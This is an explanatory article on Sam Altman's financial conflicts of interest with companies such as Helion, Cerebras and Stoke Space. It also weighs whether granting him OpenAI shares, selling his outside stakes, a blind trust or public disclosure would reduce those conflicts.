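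OpenAI's safeguards did not cover some of Altman's efforts on Helion's behalf. He asked SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, to back Helion while it was finalising a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, handled the Helion deal personally, which surprised some of his staff, Business Today reports. Son had an obvious reason to please Altman, with whom he was negotiating a far larger deal, though he may simply have liked fusion. Since OpenAI was not a party to the Helion investment, its board had no transaction to review. Thrive Capital, a major OpenAI investor that the Journal expected to lead Helion's 2026 round, presents a milder version of the same problem.

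### Cerebras and Retro Biosciences

The Cerebras contract is far larger than anything OpenAI has signed with Reddit, but Altman had much less to gain from it. OpenAI and Cerebras announced a partnership worth more than $10 billion in January 2026. OpenAI lent the chip maker $1 billion and received warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price) for millions of Cerebras shares, as well as the right to buy hardware until 2030. Fahrutdinov reports in *Sam Altman made tens of millions of dollars on OpenAI partner's IPO* that Altman first invested in 2017 and held 89,373 shares.

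Altman's Cerebras shares were worth $3.2 million at the end of 2025. They were worth about $30 million when Cerebras went public on 14 May 2026, two days after Molo asked Altman about the contract. The gain was less than 1% of Altman's estimated $4 billion fortune. The rise in Cerebras's share price also increased the value of OpenAI's warrants.

Altman's motive is therefore weak here, but little is public about how the safeguards were applied. Neither company has said who proposed the contract, whether Altman took part in the negotiations, or which directors approved it. The directors' identities matter because Brockman and D'Angelo also hold Cerebras shares. Altman also appeared in a promotional video for the share sale, in which he called Cerebras's chips the best available for fast inference (running a trained model to produce answers). He may be right about the chips, but a chief executive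 who has recused himself from a supplier's contract shouldn't help sell that supplier's shares.

OpenAI's partnership with Retro Biosciences has drawn far fewer questions than its dealings with Cerebras, although at the end of 2025 Altman's stake in Retro was worth $258 million, about 80 times his stake in Cerebras. Critics who want to know whether his investments influence OpenAI would probably learn more from the Retro partnership than from more questions about Cerebras.

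### Stoke Space and Merge Labs

In December 2025, Goel reported in *Did Altman eye a SpaceX rival?* that Altman had approached the rocket maker Stoke Space that summer. According to Goel, one proposal was for OpenAI to make a series of investments that would eventually give it control of Stoke and could have cost billions. Goel mentioned that Y Combinator had invested in Stoke, but Altman's own financial interest did not become public until the Journal's report in April 2026.

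The talks ended without a deal, so OpenAI lost no money. Sources disagree about when they ended. Goel described them as inactive in December, while Wallstreetcn reports that they continued into 2026 and that Altman was still interested. In February 2026, Altman publicly called the idea of data centres in space "ridiculous", which surprised some people involved.

Some OpenAI directors did not know about the discussions, according to the Journal's sources. Chief executives often talk to other companies about deals before telling the board, and any purchase would have needed the directors' approval. Altman may have disclosed his stake to the audit committee but not to every director. But if the account is accurate, he spent months exploring a deal with a company he partly owned, which could have cost OpenAI billions, without telling all the directors who were supposed to oversee him. This seems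 inconsistent with Taylor's testimony that Altman is "proactive and transparent" about his outside interests. The size of his stake in Stoke isn't public, so it's hard to tell how serious the conflict was.

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it was backing Merge Labs, a company Altman helped to set up that is developing brain-computer interfaces. Business Today reports that he sits on Merge's board but has no equity in it. If he has no other financial interest in Merge, he can't profit from an increase in its value, so he doesn't have the kind of financial conflict he has with Helion. He still has duties to both companies, and their interests could differ when they negotiate. He could also have an indirect stake in Merge if a fund he has invested in owns part of it, which is how he came to have an indirect stake in OpenAI.

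### What the verdict decided

Musk lost his lawsuit on 18 May 2026. KTVU reports that the jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, after a limitation period of two to three years. The jury therefore didn't have to decide whether his claims were justified, so the verdict doesn't prove that Altman's recusals were adequate or that Molo's accusations were true.

A verdict on the merits might not have settled the matter either. In May 2025, the judge had removed a claim for breach of fiduciary duty, which would have come closer to the question of whether Altman put OpenAI's interests ahead of his own. The remaining dispute was mostly about whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed a charity by building a business on top of it, and the deals with Altman's companies came up as evidence about his honesty and motives. No court has yet examined the Reddit or Helion deals the way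 the Delaware judge examined Tesla's purchase of SolarCity.

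## Would OpenAI shares align Altman's interests better than his outside stakes do?

Altman owns about a third of Helion and almost none of OpenAI, so he would gain if OpenAI overpaid Helion. One way to change that is to give him OpenAI shares. Investors were pushing for this in 2024, OpenAI's board has discussed it, and Altman now regrets not having taken any.

### The stake he never received

In June 2023 Altman joked at a conference that he had wondered about taking a single share in OpenAI "so I never have to answer this question again", Fortune (2023) reported.

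The question became serious in September 2024, when OpenAI was planning its reorganisation and raising money at a $150 billion valuation. Bloomberg reported that the company was considering giving Altman a 7% stake, worth about $10 billion. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, according to Smith (2024) in *Sam Altman could be in for a massive payday*.

Altman told employees at a staff meeting that week that talk of a "giant equity stake" was "just not true" and that there were "no current plans here", according to an unnamed attendee quoted in NBC Boston's *Sam Altman tells OpenAI staff there's no plan for him to receive*. Taylor then said in a statement that the directors had discussed whether paying Altman in equity would benefit "the company and our mission", but had not discussed specific figures or made any decision.

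Altman's denial can be reconciled with Bloomberg's report, since a board can consider a grant without planning to make one. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Sam Altman denies reports he will get a gargantuan equity stake*, treated the two as contradictory. Taylor confirmed in a statement that the directors were discussing equity, but the 7% figure remains unconfirmed.

The pressure on Altman to take shares seems to have come mainly from investors. He and Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, both told staff that investors were concerned about his lack of shares. *Why investors want startup founders to own equity* (Goldman, Hays and Kopytoff, 2024) cites a source who said Altman was resisting and thought people who didn't understand his motivation shouldn't invest. A former employee, more sceptical, guessed that he was waiting for the new structure to settle before accepting an offer.

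So far that guess has been wrong. On the day the reorganisation closed in October 2025, OpenAI said that Altman would not get a stake (Sophia, 2025, *OpenAI says CEO Altman will not get a stake in newly restructured*). The board has not announced any change since.

In an interview that Vanity Fair published on 5 October 2026, Altman called his decision not to take equity in OpenAI a mistake and "this big trust-destroying thing", according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026). He described his interest through Y Combinator as a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" and said that most people don't think about the world the way he had when he turned the shares down.

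Altman regrets not taking OpenAI shares mostly because of how it looks. People who hear that a chief executive has no financial interest in his company tend to wonder what he is getting instead, and in Altman's case that included several billion dollars of outside stakes. But a grant large enough to reassure the public might still do little to reduce the conflicts of interest those stakes create.

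### The case for giving him shares

Listed companies usually pay their top executives partly in shares, so that the executives lose money when the company does badly. Boards also tend to restrict executives' large outside holdings. Altman's position is nearly the reverse. The Wall Street Journal put his OpenAI salary for 2024 at $66,000, so nearly all of his financial incentives come from other companies.

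Andy Harrison, head of the venture capital firm S32, told Goldman and colleagues that investors would typically "be concerned if the CEO didn't have aligned interest". A 7% stake would have been fairly ordinary. Jody Thelander, a pay consultant, said that male founders whose companies had raised more than $90 million held a median stake of around 6.5%. Mark Zuckerberg owned 28.2% of Facebook when it filed to go public. These comparisons show that a grant would be normal, but not that it would make Altman a more careful buyer. Musk, for example, owned about 22% of Tesla when he pushed it to buy SolarCity.

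Ten Republican state attorneys general raised the same concern in a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, on 12 May 2026. They wrote that Altman's finances have "only limited alignment" with OpenAI's performance because he has no direct equity, according to *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*. The West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI* lists all ten states.

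The attorneys general are worried about pensions. Once OpenAI is listed, funds that track the stock market will have to hold its shares. That would make state pension schemes "forced buyers", according to their letter, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026). A retired teacher whose pension fund tracks an index can't avoid the shares the way an ordinary investor who distrusts Altman can.

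This letter, like the House committee's, relies on the Journal for its account of Altman's deals. The point about alignment follows from what he owns, so it doesn't depend on that reporting.

### The case against

OpenAI originally did not want its leaders to think like shareholders. Altman said in 2017, "We don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders" (quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*). Tracy Barba, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, told Goldman and colleagues in 2024 that investors and company leaders may start to put financial returns ahead of AI's long-term effects on society.

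At a valuation of $850 billion, a 7% stake in OpenAI would be worth $59.5 billion. If OpenAI then had to delay a new model because of a safety problem and its value fell by 10%, Altman would lose about $6 billion, more than the $4 billion Forbes estimated as his entire fortune in the spring of 2026. Without shares, he would lose almost nothing directly. That would make it easier for him to keep the promise he made in the Vanity Fair interview to put the mission first after a listing. When the interviewer asked what would happen if the share price fell, he answered, "Then it falls. Maybe it falls a lot."

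Recusal would also be much less useful against the conflict that OpenAI shares would create. Altman can in principle stay out of a contract with Helion, because it is one deal among many, but deciding which models to release and how fast to grow is most of his job. Fortune (2026) reports that the nonprofit has sole authority over "safety and security decisions" and would keep control of the for-profit's board even if it sold all its ordinary shares. But Altman also sits on the nonprofit's board. If he received a large stake in the for-profit, he should probably leave the nonprofit's board, or at least stop voting on safety.

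The objection is weaker than it was in 2019, because OpenAI's leaders already have a lot of money at stake. Brockman's shares are worth nearly $30 billion. Altman may also want OpenAI to grow quickly for reasons other than money. When Vanity Fair asked whether he did the job for power, he said that "would be closer to true", and that he wanted the most interesting and impactful job in the world. Someone with those motives might resist a costly delay even if he owned no shares.

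A grant has also become more expensive. If OpenAI issued Altman new shares amounting to 7% of the company, every existing owner's percentage would shrink, and the nonprofit's would fall from 26% to about 24%. At a valuation of $850 billion, the nonprofit would lose roughly $15 billion. A 1% grant would cost a seventh as much and would still be worth $8.5 billion, about twice Forbes's estimate of his fortune. If the board only wants Altman to care about OpenAI's value, a 1% grant would probably have most of the effect of a 7% grant.

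### How much difference 7% would make

None of this settles whether shares would discourage Altman from favouring his own companies. The calculation below is the author's own and deliberately simple.

Suppose Altman owns a fraction *h* of a supplier and a fraction *s* of OpenAI, and OpenAI overpays the supplier by one dollar. Altman gains *h* dollars through the supplier and loses *s* dollars through OpenAI, for a net gain of *h − s*. This ignores tax and assumes that each company's value changes by exactly the amount of the overpayment. The table applies the formula to an overpayment of $100 million, using his share of Reddit at the time of its 2024 deal with OpenAI and a valuation of $100 billion for Stripe.

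| Supplier | Altman's share | His gain with no OpenAI shares | His gain with 7% of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helion | About one third | $33 million | $26 million |
| Reddit (2024) | 7.6% | $7.6 million | $0.6 million |
| Stripe | About 0.6% | $0.6 million | Loss of $6.4 million |

A grant of OpenAI shares would work as investors hope in deals with Stripe, because Altman would lose money whenever OpenAI overpaid. It would also have removed most of his incentive to overpay in the Reddit deal. But it would barely help with Helion, the most important conflict. Altman would need to own a third of OpenAI, a stake worth about $283 billion, to have nothing to gain from OpenAI overpaying Helion.

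Shares could also influence Altman by making any outside gain look small, since a 7% stake in OpenAI would be worth $59.5 billion. The $500 million Helion proposal is a good test, because it would have raised the fusion company's valuation from $5.4 billion to about $35 billion. His Helion stake would have risen from about $1.65 billion to about $10.7 billion before dilution. If he owned 7% of OpenAI, a 15% fall in its value would cost him as much as that gain of roughly $9 billion.

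If Altman thought that pushing for Helion might cause a scandal, derail the stock-market listing or seriously distract OpenAI's staff, a 7% stake in OpenAI would give him a strong reason to stop. He gained at least $2.4 billion from the smaller round that Helion (2026) announced in June, and with a 7% stake he would lose about that much if OpenAI's value fell by about 4%.

But OpenAI is now so big that a bad investment in Helion would not have reduced its value by anything like 15%. If OpenAI had invested the full $500 million and lost all of it, Altman's 7% stake would have fallen by $35 million. His paper gain from the higher Helion valuation would have been more than 250 times as large.

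A grant would therefore give Altman a much greater interest in OpenAI's success, and would resolve conflicts where he owns only a very small share of the supplier. But it wouldn't make him impartial about a deal with Helion. The formula probably also overstates the grant's benefit, because a contract with OpenAI can raise a company's valuation by much more than the contract is worth, as seems to have happened with Reddit.

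Altman might reply that this overstates how much he cares about money, since he told Vanity Fair that there is no more "stuff" he wants. If that is true, his outside stakes are less worrying, but OpenAI shares would also motivate him less. He has borrowed against startup shares to buy into more companies, which suggests that he still has uses for money, even if he doesn't want to spend it on himself.

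### Alternatives to a grant

In the formula, selling seven percentage points of Helion has the same effect as giving Altman 7% of OpenAI. At Helion's June 2026 valuation, the shares he sold would be worth about $1.1 billion, while the OpenAI grant would be worth $59.5 billion. Selling his whole Helion stake would remove the incentive, unless he kept a right to later payments.

Altman's Helion stake would be harder to sell than his Reddit stake was, because other investors might take a sale as a sign that he had lost confidence in the technology. If he sells after an OpenAI contract has pushed up the price, he also keeps the gain that the sale was supposed to prevent.

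In a blind trust, an independent trustee manages someone's investments without telling them what it buys and sells. This works once the owner no longer knows what they own. Altman would still know that he had put about a third of Helion into the trust, and he would probably hear about it if the trustee sold such a large holding. Until the sale, he would still gain the same $33 million from an overpayment. For this reason, American federal ethics rules treat the original assets in an official's blind trust as a potential conflict until the trustee disposes of them. A trust would be more useful for Altman's future investments, and it could also take away his vote as a Helion shareholder.

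**A ban on new investments** would leave the existing conflicts in place but stop them from growing. It would have been valuable at OpenAI, where Altman took part in the funding round that Helion (2025) announced that January, ten months after OpenAI said it was strengthening its conflict-of-interest policy and after the two companies had signed an energy agreement. The board may have reviewed and approved his investment, but it is hard to see what OpenAI gained from letting him add to his largest conflict. A ban would need to cover his family office and the funds he controls, or he could go on investing through them. Altman would also give something up, since shareholders who sit out a funding round usually end up with a smaller percentage of the company.

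**Public disclosure of each deal.** This is what the attorneys general asked for. Neither they nor the House Oversight Committee publicly requested a sale, a blind trust or a ban. According to Columbia Gorge News, the attorneys general want OpenAI's filings to cover:

- all of Altman's direct and indirect investments in companies that do business with OpenAI or may do so in future
- every transaction in which he sought OpenAI's support for a company he had invested in, and how the board reviewed, approved or rejected it
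- the board's findings about his candour in November 2023, and what it has done since
- the rules that will govern his conflicts after the listing

Disclosure doesn't change what Altman gains from an overpayment, but it makes the overpayment harder to hide. The request also goes further than the ordinary rules for listed companies. It would cover Stripe despite the 10% threshold, as well as proposals that OpenAI turned down, such as the Helion investment. The rejected proposals would be especially informative because they would show whether the directors ever refuse him.

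The attorneys general can't impose these terms, and the SEC may not be keen to. The Journal reported that under its current chairman, Paul Atkins, the agency is bringing fewer enforcement cases against alleged Wall Street rule-breakers. Altman has also ruled out a listing in 2026, so investors may wait some time for the filings. OpenAI could publish most of this information now, without giving Altman any shares or making him sell any.
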